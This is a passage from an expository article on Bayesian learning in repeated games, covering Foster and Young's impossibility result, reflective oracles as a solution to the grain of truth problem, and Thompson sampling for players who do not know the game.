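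Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might settle into a pattern without randomizing, or might randomize for the sake of later rounds. Foster and Young rule out both possibilities. Each player can secure an expected payoff near 0 by tossing a coin, and the two payoffs add up to almost 0. So if both predict well for long enough, neither can expect much more than 0. But if one clearly favoured an action, the other would foresee it and expect to profit. Both must therefore randomize in each of the next m rounds, for any m.

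During such a stretch, player 1 must be indifferent between playing heads m times in a row and playing tails m times in a row, if he plays optimally afterwards in both cases. For large enough m, raising his payoffs for heads slightly while keeping everything else fixed always increases the advantage of heads over tails, so the two can be equally good for only one size of increase. A draw from a continuous distribution equals that value with probability zero.

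The full theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every Nash equilibrium gives positive probability to every action. Before play starts, a small random amount is added to each payoff, and each player sees only his own payoffs. If these changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play doesn't approach a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of his forecasts tends to 0, which allows occasional mistakes. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, both players would learn if their beliefs had a grain of truth, so for almost all payoffs at least one player's beliefs lack it.

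### Replies in game theory

Foster and Young's argument depends on exact optimization. If players only have to come within ε of the best payoff, they can randomize between actions they value almost equally, and the proof no longer applies. Yuichi Noguchi used this freedom to construct priors that lead players to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any infinitely repeated game, provided they respond approximately optimally and their choices vary smoothly with their forecasts. Nachbar's theorem already allows for such small errors, so answering it requires a different approach.

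The result also depends on what the players must predict. Foster and Young compare each forecast with what the opponent will do given his private payoffs. *Belief Learning* describes a weaker standard. A player can learn to forecast as well as someone who knows which strategy the opponent would use for each set of payoffs he might have, but not which payoffs he actually has. The opponent's actions may look like fair coin tosses to such a forecaster, even though the opponent never randomizes. John Harsanyi proposed this interpretation of randomized equilibria in 1973.

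If the players' prior gives positive probability to the exact payoffs, the two standards agree in the long run. In matching pennies, for example, players with such a prior who learn to predict each other end up playing heads and tails with equal probability. The impossibility thus comes partly from using a prior that spreads belief over a continuum of payoffs and gives no single one positive probability.

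Other replies weaken the condition on beliefs. Absolute continuity gives strong merging, but players who discount the future need accurate forecasts only for a limited number of rounds ahead. Nachbar cites weaker sufficient conditions by Lehrer and Smorodinsky and by Alvaro Sandroni. These conditions make the theorem apply to more beliefs, but they don't remove the conflict that Nachbar found. His learnability condition is even weaker and allows bad forecasts in some rounds.

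Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, questions Nachbar's requirement that players learn every strategy in the sets, because convergence to equilibrium requires only that they learn to predict optimal play. Norman finds that this weaker form of learnability is compatible with consistency in many of the games Nachbar covers, including coordination games.

A simple coordination game suggests why this helps. Both players win 1 if they choose different actions and lose 1 if they choose the same one. The evil twin of a strategy is a copy of it, so if one player uses the strategy and the other uses its twin, both lose every round. No rational player who foresaw this would keep using the twin, so the other player can leave it out of his beliefs at little risk. In matching pennies, by contrast, the evil twin is a best response to the original strategy, so a rational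 opponent who could predict the original would use it.

Noguchi traces the problem to a related requirement in Nachbar's definition of learnability, that a player must learn to predict his opponent whichever strategy the player uses from his own set. A player who has already chosen a strategy needs accurate forecasts only for the course of play it leads to.

Beliefs also have to reflect the opponent's payoffs. *Belief Learning* notes that no forecasting rule that ignores those payoffs can ensure, in every game, that players who best respond learn to predict each other. Nachbar's closure condition ignores payoffs, and he concedes that it may therefore be too strong. The article says it is an open question whether a weaker but still interesting condition would be compatible with the other requirements.

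Players who fail to predict each other can still appear to play an equilibrium. When both players in matching pennies use Laplace's rule, each shows heads in about half of all rounds in the long run, as in the Nash equilibrium, but the sequence usually contains patterns that coin tosses would not produce. In some games with more actions, even the frequencies never settle, and play goes through cycles that are obvious to an observer but that the players never detect.

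Players have more options if they don't have to follow Bayes's rule. In Foster and Young's 2003 model, players mostly optimize against a fixed forecasting rule but occasionally replace it, which amounts to abandoning their prior. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism as another possible solution, because a player's hypothesis can then be a partial description that fits the opponent's true strategy along with many others.

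## Players who share a reflective oracle

Bayesian players who consult the same reflective oracle can all have a grain of truth about one another, over a very large class of strategies. This imaginary device answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the device themselves. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) defined it in *Reflective Oracles* and applied it to one-shot games. Leike and colleagues used it in 2016 to address the grain of truth problem, and Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended their solution in 2025.

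### What the oracle answers

A query names a program T, an input x and a rational number p between 0 and 1. Programs can toss coins and consult the oracle, so their output may be random. Suppose for now that T always stops and prints a 0 or a 1. The oracle then follows two rules:

- If T prints a 1 on input x with a probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If T prints a 1 on input x with a probability below p, the oracle answers no.

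If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of answering yes. It randomizes separately each time, so repeating the query can give a different answer.

The oracle needs this freedom because a program can contain a description of its own code and query the oracle about its own output. Suppose a program queries whether it will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program prints a 1 with probability 1 − a.

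If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes. Then a would be 1 and the program would never print a 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always print a 1, which is also a contradiction. So a must be 1/2, which means every reflective oracle answers this query at random, with equal chances of yes and no.

The required probability of a yes depends on the program. If the program queries the oracle about 0.7 instead of 1/2, the same argument gives 1 − a = 0.7, so the oracle must answer yes 30% of the time. The program can't make the oracle wrong by repeating the query. If it queries the oracle about 1/2 99 times and does the opposite of the majority answer, the probability of a yes to each query must still be 1/2.

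### Programs that may never stop

Some programs don't always print anything. For example, a program might print a 1 with probability 0.3, print a 0 with probability 0.5, and run forever with probability 0.2. In Solomonoff's mixture, this program gives a semimeasure whose probabilities for the next bit add up to only 0.8.

A reflective oracle divides the missing probability, 0.2 in the example, between the two symbols. For each program and input it has a threshold q, and it answers yes for every p below q and no for every p above q. The threshold must be at least the probability of a 1 and at most one minus the probability of a 0, so in the example q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. We can then treat q as the program's *completed* probability of printing a 1, and 1 − q as its completed probability of printing a 0. If a program always stops, no probability is missing and q is its true probability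 of printing a 1.

Any program that can consult the oracle can find q by repeated halving. Suppose q is 0.4. The oracle answers no for 1/2, yes for 1/4, yes for 3/8 and no for 7/16, so q lies between 0.375 and 0.4375. Ten queries narrow the range to less than a thousandth. The search never runs the program in question, so it can't get stuck in an endless loop.

The oracle's answers needn't reveal whether a program stops. Suppose a program prints a 1 if a long search succeeds and otherwise runs forever. Then q must be 1 if the search succeeds, but it can also be 1 if the search fails, because any value from 0 to 1 is allowed in that case. Leike and colleagues prove that no single method for deciding whether programs stop works with every reflective oracle.

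### Why such an oracle exists

An infinite table can list a completed probability for every program at every stage of its computation, and a probability of a yes for every query. We revise each entry using the others. A query's new entry is 1 if the program's listed probability is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if it equals p. If a program's next step is a coin toss, its new entry is the average of the entries for the two possible results. If the next step is a query, the new entry is the average of the entries for the two answers, weighted by the answers' listed probabilities. If these rules allow every entry to stay the same, the table gives a reflective oracle.

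For the program that does the opposite of the answer about itself, the important entry is a. If we start with a = 0.2, the program prints a 1 with probability 0.8, so the revised a is 1. Later revisions alternate between 0 and 1, and only a = 1/2 can stay the same.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a table of this kind always exists, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. (John Nash used the original theorem to prove that games have equilibria.) One condition of the theorem is that any average of two permitted revisions is also permitted. Allowing random answers meets this condition, because the average of a definite yes and a definite no is a random answer.

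This proof doesn't show how to find the table, but Leike and colleagues give a search that finds one in the limit. At stage k, the search uses only the first k queries on a list of all queries, and probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the relevant programs for k steps to check whether a partial table already breaks the rules. If the table passes, the search extends it to the next stage, changing each old entry by at most 2^(−(k+1)). If no extension passes, the search goes back and tries another table.

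The search returns to any given stage only finitely often, because each stage has only finitely many tables to try and rounding the entries of a reflective oracle gives an infinite chain of partial tables that pass. The entries therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle.

Nobody can tell when the search has returned to a stage for the last time, so this oracle is limit-computable but not computable. No reflective oracle is computable, because a program that could calculate the probability of a yes to a query about itself could output the opposite with certainty, making the oracle's answer wrong.

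### Best responses that stay in the class

The class of strategies that a program can carry out with the help of one fixed reflective oracle contains every computable strategy, including the grim-trigger strategies, tit-for-tat and the strategy that probes for tit-for-tat. It also contains strategies that depend on what other programs in the class will probably do.

A program can list the whole class by listing all programs that may consult the oracle, because completion turns each of them into a strategy with proper probabilities. Programs that always choose an action keep their original probabilities, so no strategy is lost. Without the oracle, no program can list exactly the computable strategies.

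The class also contains a best response to each of its members. Suppose a player knows the game, whose payoffs are computable, and believes that his opponent uses some strategy in the class. With the oracle's help, he can calculate the expected payoff of each action as precisely as he likes by looking far enough ahead. With payoffs of at most 4 per round and a discount factor of 0.9, the rounds after the first 100 add at most about 0.001 to the expected payoff.

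Ties are the difficulty. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program that refines its estimates until one action is ahead will never stop. The solution is to scale the values V to lie between 0 and 1 and write a program that prints a 1 with probability

(V(cooperate) − V(defect) + 1) / 2.

The player asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, then cooperates if the answer is yes and defects if it is no. The oracle always answers yes if cooperating is better and no if defecting is better. If the two are equally good, the answer may be random, but either action is then a best response. A player with more than two actions can compare them in pairs.

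Fallenstein and colleagues show that if players in a one-shot game choose this way and know each other's programs, they play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the oracle's random answers therefore make each player show heads with probability 1/2. Leike and colleagues extend this to games that continue forever, showing that every computable game has strategies in the class that are best responses to each other, even after histories that never occur.

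### A mixture inside the class

In those results, the players already know each other's strategies. Players who have to learn them need a mixture over the whole class, and the argument about best responses applies to this mixture only if it belongs to the class.

If the prior weights are computable and sum to 1, the mixture is in the class, because a program can use the oracle to calculate each strategy's probabilities and then their weighted average. But a program can only approximate Solomonoff's weights from below, so the mixture's probability for the next action is again a ratio of two rising estimates.

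Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a program Q that uses its own completed output. For a strategy π and a history x, let π(x) be the product of the probabilities that π gives to the player's own actions in x. Let ζ (the Greek letter zeta) be the completed strategy of Q, and define ζ(x) in the same way. After the history x, Q chooses action a with probability

(w₁π₁(xa) + w₂π₂(xa) + …) / ζ(x),

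where w₁, w₂, … are the prior weights and xa is the history x followed by the action a.

Q still has a rising estimate of the numerator, but it can now compute the denominator to any precision by binary search. It avoids circularity because ζ(x) depends only on earlier choices, whose probabilities Q gets from the oracle without running itself. This gives Q a rising estimate of the whole fraction, which is enough for a program to choose actions with these probabilities. If the probabilities sum to less than 1, Q sometimes runs forever, and the oracle divides the missing probability among the actions.

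Completion can only raise an action's probability. So ζ's probability for a after x is at least the fraction above, and multiplying by ζ(x) gives

ζ(xa) ≥ w₁π₁(xa) + w₂π₂(xa) + … ≥ wᵢπᵢ(xa) for every i.

Thus ζ dominates every strategy in the class and belongs to the class itself.

Suppose there are only two strategies, "always heads" with weight 1/2 and a fair coin with weight 1/4. For the first action, Q outputs heads with probability 0.625, outputs tails with probability 0.125 and runs forever with probability 0.25. If the oracle divides the missing 0.25 equally, ζ's probability of heads is 0.75. After one head, Q outputs another with probability (1/2 + 1/16) / 0.75 = 0.75. So however the oracle completes the second choice, ζ gives two heads in a row a probability of at least 0.75 · 0.75 = 0.5625, the minimum set by the weighted sum.

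The same construction gives a mixture over sequences that can predict worlds that contain the mixture itself. The ordinary Solomonoff mixture fails in the contrary world, which always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. With a reflective oracle, the contrary world belongs to the mixture's hypothesis class because it is a program that queries the oracle on whether the mixture gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

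Suppose the contrary world has a weight of 0.6, and the other hypotheses contribute 0.15 to the mixture's probability of a 1. If the mixture's probability were above 1/2, the contrary world would be certain to output a 0, and the mixture's probability would be only 0.15. If it were below 1/2, the contrary world would be certain to output a 1, and the mixture's probability would be 0.75. The mixture's probability must therefore be exactly 1/2. The oracle answers at random so that the contrary world outputs a 1 with probability 0.35/0.6, about 0.58. As the contrary world's weight approaches 1, this probability approaches 1/2, and the mixture's forecast becomes correct.

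### Convergence in known games

Each player uses ζ to predict every opponent and plays a best response from the class. Such a response exists because ζ is in the class. Since ζ also dominates the class, each opponent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about that response. This holds even though all the players are Bayesians of equal power.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that in any repeated game with computable payoffs, if the players know their own payoffs and see all actions, then for every ε > 0 they will, with probability 1, eventually play almost as in some ε-Nash equilibrium.

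In matching pennies, players who have no wish to randomize end up doing so. Suppose both care only about the current round, and the matcher gives the mismatcher a probability above 1/2 of showing heads, so he shows heads for certain. If the mismatcher gives this a probability above 1/2, he shows tails, and the matcher's forecast is off by more than 1/2. Otherwise, the mismatcher's own forecast is off by at least 1/2. The other cases are similar, so in each round where either player isn't exactly indifferent, at least one of the two forecasts is off by 1/2 or more.

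The limit on squared errors for a mixture with a grain of truth allows only a finite number of such rounds. If ζ gives the opponent's strategy a weight of w, the expected number of rounds in which a player's forecast is off by at least 1/2 is at most 2 ln(1/w). With weights of 2^(−1000), the bound is about 2,800 rounds for the two players together. So with probability 1, both forecasts are exactly 1/2 from some round on. Both players are then indifferent, and the oracle's random answers determine what they show. Since forecasts also converge to the true probabilities, each player's probability of heads approaches 1/2.

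In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's result "immediately implies" convergence for players of this kind. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, point out that the paper contained no proof. It used a mixture over whole environments, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires beliefs about each opponent's strategy. It also didn't explicitly construct the class of strategies or show that the class meets the theorem's conditions. Leike and colleagues also said that the players have to know that their opponents are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

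The 2025 paper also allows more than two actions. The oracle then answers separate queries about each action, so the definition must require that the completed probabilities sum to 1. If the players have different sets of actions, the oracle must also complete each player's strategy over that player's own actions.

### How the impossibility results are avoided

Nachbar proved that, in many games, the players' sets of strategies cannot meet four conditions at once, whatever the players believe. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class meets three of them. Players learn to predict every strategy in the class because ζ dominates it. The class is closed under simple changes because a program can run another program and relabel its actions. It also contains best responses.

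The condition on deterministic counterparts fails. Such a counterpart may take only actions that the randomizing original might take. A counterexample uses a list of all programs, T₁, T₂, …, and a strategy with two available actions. In round t, this strategy queries the oracle about what Tₜ would probably do, then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, say at number 58. In round 58, the contrary strategy is certain to choose the other action, so no deterministic strategy in the class can serve as its counterpart.

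This failure matters because Nachbar's proof works only if the counterparts cover randomizing strategies. Best responses in the new class may randomize whenever two actions are tied. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic best responses always exist, but they usually lie outside the class. A player following one would need a consistent way to settle exact ties, which the oracle doesn't provide.

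The new result doesn't conflict with Foster and Young's theorem, which holds for almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution. The new result requires computable payoffs, and because there are only countably many of these, a continuous distribution gives them probability 0.

Foster and Young's argument stops working when payoffs are restricted to computable values. For players who care only about the current round, each possible forecast gives one equation that a player's payoffs must satisfy for him to be indifferent. These countably many equations can together cover every computable payoff, but they cover only a set of probability 0 among real-valued payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal, because it influences the mixture when it completes programs that may never stop. If the payoffs come from a continuum, Foster and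 Young's result still holds, even when the players share an oracle.

### Must all players share one oracle?

The most serious objection is that the players need the same oracle. Suppose two players each choose left or right once, and both win 1 if they choose the same side. To find his best action, each player in effect asks the oracle whether the other will choose left with probability above 1/2. Three sets of answers are consistent: one leads both players to choose left, one leads both to choose right, and one leads each to choose left with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that for every Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

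If one player's oracle selects left and the other's selects right, both players lose even though each follows their own oracle correctly. In a repeated game, they might learn from such failures, but the convergence theorem no longer guarantees that they will. A strategy that uses one oracle may lie outside the class of strategies defined by the other, so the opponent's beliefs may not contain a grain of truth.

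Sharing an oracle therefore partly coordinates the players before the game starts. This resembles Nachbar's complaint that players who are sure to learn must have part of the equilibrium built into their beliefs. But much less is built in than when each player already knows the other's equilibrium strategy, because these players start with beliefs spread over every strategy in the class and still have to learn which one they face.

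Wyeth and colleagues concede that a shared oracle is hard to justify for human players, but argue that people have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning must end somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it ends. They find a single oracle reasonable for an agent that predicts both itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest that a shared oracle might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The other players don't have to use an oracle, since the class contains every computable strategy, whichever oracle we choose.

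New results by Kusum suggest that a player could learn something even about an opponent outside the class. Kusum studies a mixture that uses a reflective oracle to predict a binary sequence. Suppose the true probability of a 1 always lies between computable limits, such as 0.6 and 0.8, but can vary in any way between them. Kusum proves that, with probability 1, the mixture's forecasts end up within those limits or arbitrarily close to them.

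The proof compares the mixture with a hypothesis that copies its forecasts but moves any forecast outside the limits to the nearest limit. A program with access to the oracle can compute this hypothesis, so the hypothesis is in the class, and the mixture's excess log loss relative to it is bounded. But each time the mixture's forecast is outside the limits, the corrected forecast has a lower expected log loss, so the squared distances from the limits must have a finite expected sum. The limits can depend on the history and apply to only some of the symbols. For example, if every even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it, the mixture learns this even if the odd-numbered symbols follow no computable rule. These theorems are about prediction and don't show that players with different oracles reach an equilibrium.

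### Many oracles and no practical algorithm

Different oracles can also produce different classes. If a program never prints anything, the rules allow an oracle to complete it in any way. Wyeth and colleagues use this to show that every probability distribution, even an uncomputable one, is in the class of some reflective oracle. The computable distributions are in the class of every oracle, and it is an open question whether any others are.

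The convergence theorem holds for every reflective oracle, but because of this variety, we can't use it to predict which equilibrium the players will approach unless we know the oracle. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem leaves the same question open. Fallenstein and colleagues regard the correspondence between oracles and equilibria as a foundation for classical game theory. It recovers all the usual equilibria while treating players as ordinary programs in the environment.

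Reflective oracles may not be the only way to solve the grain of truth problem. Meulemans and colleagues define an oracle that answers questions about the universal mixture itself instead of about individual programs. Kusum shows that a suitable mixture's predictions can contain all the information needed to describe its class. Each prediction a hypothesis makes has its own reserved history. If the hypothesis predicts a 1 with probability p, the mixture predicts a 1 with probability 1/3 + p/3 after the reserved history, so a program can recover p. Every infinite sequence passes through at most one reserved history, so these changes reduce the mixture's probability for any sequence by at most a factor of three, and the mixture still dominates the class.

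None of this gives a practical algorithm. The search for a limit-computable oracle already has about 10³⁰ possible partial tables at stage ten, and a player running it can never tell how close its current answers are to the final ones. As with Solomonoff's predictor, Putnam's argument applies to a player who stops the search by a computable rule. Leike and colleagues reply that a limit-computable solution can at least be approximated, which suggests to them that practical methods could follow. Wyeth and colleagues describe computability theory as only a conceptual tool for solving a problem in game theory.

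Smaller versions of the oracle are easier to compute. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of queries about programs that consult the oracle only on queries in the set, and only a limited number of times. They construct an ordinary finite game whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers to all these queries, so any algorithm that finds equilibria can supply the answers. A three-player game is enough for the program that queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite. This method doesn't extend to ζ, which depends on infinitely many programs.

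## Players who do not know the game

The players in the previous section know the game's payoffs and see every action. A player who also has to learn the rules can have a grain of truth, correctly predict everything that happens to him, and still play badly forever. He can avoid this by repeatedly drawing one hypothesis at random and acting on it, but the experiments this involves can greatly reduce his payoffs.

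### On-path and off-path prediction

Each of the player's hypotheses now describes a whole subjective environment, including the game's rules and rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a strategy is its expected discounted reward, rescaled so that a reward of 1 in every round has value 1.

A grain of truth makes the player's forecasts accurate on the path that his own actions produce. In their paper on the grain of truth problem, Leike and colleagues state that if the player follows a strategy π, the value he expects from π converges to its true value with probability 1. This result doesn't extend to strategies he isn't following, because he never sees what they would lead to. An agent that only observes doesn't have this problem, because it has only one sequence to predict.

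### A player who never explores

Leike and colleagues show the consequences in matching pennies, where a win now gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0. The matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either player could win every round against the other's strategy, the matcher by always showing heads and the mismatcher by repeating tails, tails, heads. Yet each player can have a prior that contains a grain of truth and makes his poor strategy Bayes-optimal.

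The construction comes from Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, who call such a prior dogmatic. It starts from a mixture ξ over the whole class and a strategy π that the player is to follow. A new hypothesis ν gives the same probabilities as ξ as long as the player follows π, and a reward of 0 forever once he deviates. The dogmatic mixture is

½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

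The player's prior mixes ν with ξ, so it still gives positive weight to every hypothesis in ξ, including the true one. But ν and ξ make the same predictions while the player follows π, so their relative weights never change. With ε = 0.1, ν keeps 10/11 of the weight. Since ν predicts no reward after a deviation, the player would value deviating at no more than 1/11, or about 0.09, even if ξ predicted the maximum reward. He therefore follows π as long as he expects a value above 0.1 from it.

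For the mismatcher with a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of always showing heads stays between 0.30 and 0.37. His expectation converges to the true value, and ε can be chosen small enough to allow for his less accurate early forecasts. He learns to predict his losses with near certainty, but he never shows tails because he thinks it would probably end all his rewards.

A player who knew that the game was matching pennies couldn't believe this, because tossing a coin guarantees him an expected reward of 1/2. In Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, play approaches an equilibrium even if players have wrong beliefs about deviations, because we can change the opponents' off-path strategies to make those beliefs nearly true. Here no opponent's strategy could carry out the punishment the player fears, so his play doesn't approach an equilibrium.

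Less contrived priors also cause problems. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) cites Laurent Orseau's proof that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior learns to act optimally in every computable environment, even on average over time. In Leike's version, the agent eventually stops taking an exploratory action that lowers its reward, so it fails in an environment that is identical up to that point and then starts to reward the action.

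### Asymptotic optimality

Let V*(h) be the highest value that any strategy can achieve in the true environment after a history h, and let V^π(h) be the value of the player's strategy π. The strategy is asymptotically optimal in mean if, for every environment in the class,

E[V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ)] → 0 as t → ∞,

where hₜ is the history that π has produced by round t. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the difference itself to tend to 0 with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of its average over time. All three compare strategies from the player's current position, so they ignore any opportunities he has already destroyed.

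Occasional random moves aren't enough to meet this standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that an agent that moves randomly with probability 1/t at step t may miss features of the environment that appear ever more rarely. Some rewards also come only after a long series of correct moves.

### Thompson sampling

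William Thompson proposed a better method in 1933 for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extend it to any countable class of environments:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight.
2. Follow a strategy that is optimal under this hypothesis for one effective horizon.
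3. Draw again, using the weights updated on everything seen so far.

The effective horizon is the number of rounds after which the remaining rewards make up at most a share ε of the total discount weight. With a constant discount factor γ, it is the smallest k for which γᵏ ≤ ε. For γ = 0.9 this is 22 rounds if ε is 0.1 and 44 if ε is 0.01. The player lets ε shrink towards 0, so he follows the hypotheses he draws later for longer.

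Suppose the mismatcher with the dogmatic prior uses this method while the matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails. At first the mismatcher usually draws ν and shows heads. But the true hypothesis keeps a positive weight, so he eventually draws it unless another hypothesis makes him deviate first. When he draws it, he shows tails, tails, heads and wins. His first win after a deviation permanently rules out ν.

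Leike explains why this works in general. When the player acts on a hypothesis that overestimates the achievable reward, he earns less than it predicts, so the hypothesis loses weight. When he acts on a hypothesis that underestimates the reward, such as ν, the environment may behave exactly as predicted, so the hypothesis can survive. It loses weight when he draws an accurate hypothesis instead and earns more than the underestimate allows. A Bayes-optimal player acts on the average of all his hypotheses, so he might never test an underestimate this way.

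This argument is easy to make exact when rewards are deterministic. When they are random, a disappointing result may just be bad luck, so Leike and colleagues use a different proof. It relies on the fact that the hypotheses that keep substantial weight come to agree about the results of the player's actual behaviour, which for a Thompson sampler includes the random draws. If a hypothesis ρ has a weight of at least w, he draws it twice in a row with a probability of at least w². Any disagreement about the results of ρ's optimal strategy therefore causes a disagreement at least w² times as large about the results of his actual behaviour. Since the hypotheses come to agree about his actual behaviour, they must also come to agree about ρ's optimal strategy.

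The surviving hypotheses thus agree about each other's optimal strategies. Let μ be the true environment, ρ the hypothesis he draws, and π(μ) and π(ρ) their optimal strategies. Then

value of π(μ) in μ ≈ value of π(μ) in ρ ≤ value of π(ρ) in ρ ≈ value of π(ρ) in μ.

The strategy he follows is therefore almost as good as the best one.

Convergence in mean still allows mistakes to recur forever. In an example from the Thompson sampling paper, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and a detour takes two moves that give none. Under each false hypothesis, the detour leads to something better after a certain date, but in fact it never does. A failed attempt refutes only the hypotheses whose dates have passed, so the player makes infinitely many attempts, though the probability of an attempt at any given time tends to 0. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves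 convergence with probability 1 for a different agent, which explores more when it expects to learn more. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so exploration declines toward zero.

### Convergence in unknown games

Players who use Thompson sampling can learn the game and each other's strategies at the same time. Wyeth and colleagues prove that there are limit-computable strategies for which, in every computable game and for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is an ε-best response to the others tends to 1. With finitely many players, the probability that they all play ε-best responses at once, and so are in an ε-Nash equilibrium, also tends to 1. The game need not be repeated, and the players need not know that other players exist.

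The proof assumes that each player's strategy is asymptotically optimal in mean. Since each player's subjective environment belongs to his class, the expected gap between his value and the best possible value tends to 0. The probability that this gap exceeds ε is at most the expected gap divided by ε, so this probability also tends to 0.

Apart from finite sets of actions and observations and a computable discount function, the theorem relies on these assumptions:

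- **A class that includes the other players.** It contains every environment that a program with the shared reflective oracle can generate. A program can simulate the game together with the other players' strategies, so every subjective environment is in the class.
- **Usable prior weights.** The weights are positive and sum to 1, and a program can calculate each of them to any precision with the oracle's help. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on over a list of programs would do.

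Solomonoff's weights don't qualify because they sum to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a Thompson sampler using such weights may fail to draw any hypothesis and get stuck, though Leike and colleagues called the shortfall unimportant in 2016. For players who know the game, the oracle can repair such a mixture by completing its predictions. But a Thompson sampler needs the individual weights, which might not sum to 1 if the oracle completed each one separately.

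This is also why the theorem needs the strong grain of truth condition, which gives every possible subjective environment positive prior weight. Absolute continuity ensures accurate forecasts only on the path of the player's own strategy, but a Thompson sampler must be able to draw the true environment and find out where the optimal strategy for that environment leads.

The condition also requires the class to contain the players' own strategies, which now use Thompson sampling instead of the Bayes-optimal strategy. A Thompson sampler's actions depend on which hypothesis it drew, but a strategy may depend only on the history. Wyeth and colleagues solve this by calculating the probability that each hypothesis was drawn, given the actions since the last draw, and using these probabilities to average the corresponding strategies. A program with access to the oracle can do this.

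### What the players gain and lose

Unlike the theorem for known games, the theorem for unknown games doesn't require players to know their payoffs or see each other's actions. Players can also discount the future differently and draw new hypotheses at different times. Leike shows that two Thompson samplers playing matching pennies eventually choose heads and tails with almost equal probability in most rounds, since otherwise one could exploit the other. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium.

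Players who know the game eventually stay close to equilibrium play with probability 1. The guarantee for Thompson samplers is weaker because it allows them to keep making occasional mistakes. Neither theorem ensures good responses after histories that never occur.

Giving up Bayesian optimality can also greatly reduce a player's payoff. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the section on Bayesian players, with a discount factor of 0.9. A player faces an opponent who cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. The player gives this strategy a weight of 0.99 and the strategy "always cooperate" a weight of 0.01. Under his beliefs, defecting forever is worth about 13.3 and cooperating is worth 30, so a Bayes-optimal player cooperates forever. The weights don't change while both cooperate, so a Thompson sampler has a 1% chance at every draw of acting on "always cooperate". Eventually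 he does so and defects, and the opponent then defects forever.

Afterwards, defecting is the best he can do, so his play counts as asymptotically optimal. The Bayes-optimal player's caution is justified here, unlike the mismatcher's fear of showing tails, but neither player can tell whether his caution is justified from what he sees in the course of his own play.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If the true environment never offers nearly maximal rewards forever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. When the event is its own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues extend the result to weakly optimal agents and include Thompson sampling among them, though the Thompson sampling paper left open whether it is weakly optimal. Their alternative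 agent leaves exploration to a mentor, much as Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent does, and is no longer guaranteed to be optimal in every environment.

Leike and colleagues prove that if players can always recover from their mistakes, and discounting meets some conditions, the gap between a Thompson sampler's average reward per round and the best possible average tends to 0. The recovery assumption is very strong when the discount factor is constant, because players then have to recover ever faster.

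### The Bayes-Savage proposal

Even when every mistake is reversible, Thompson sampling may lose reward for many effective horizons before it converges. In an example adapted from the Thompson sampling paper, one option always pays 0.95. Of 100 others, one pays 1 and the rest pay 0, and the player considers each equally likely to be the one that pays 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayes-optimal player takes the 0.95 forever. A Thompson sampler tries 49.5 wrong options on average and stays with each for an effective horizon. If that is 22 rounds, he earns nothing for about 1,089 rounds on average. Measured from the start, his strategy is worth about 0.01, compared with 0.95 for the Bayes-optimal one.

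Critics who raise this problem expect milder exploration to be enough under some assumptions. They also propose a separate approach to the grain of truth problem, a decision rule for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only partly. The hypotheses of their Bayes-Savage agent are convex sets of distributions, like those of an infra-Bayesian agent. The agent combines its hypotheses by taking every possible selection of one distribution from each set and averaging each selection using the prior weights. It then follows Leonard Savage's rule of minimizing the largest possible regret over the combined set, rather than maximizing its worst-case payoff. Regret is the difference between the agent's expected payoff and the best that any strategy could have achieved under the same distribution.

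Suppose a player has ten rounds and a safe option that pays 0.4. Another option pays either 0 in every round or 1 in every round, and he has no probabilities for the two cases.

| Strategy | Payoff if the other option pays 0 | Payoff if it pays 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe option | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Try the other option once, then keep the better one | 3.6 | 10 | 0.4 |

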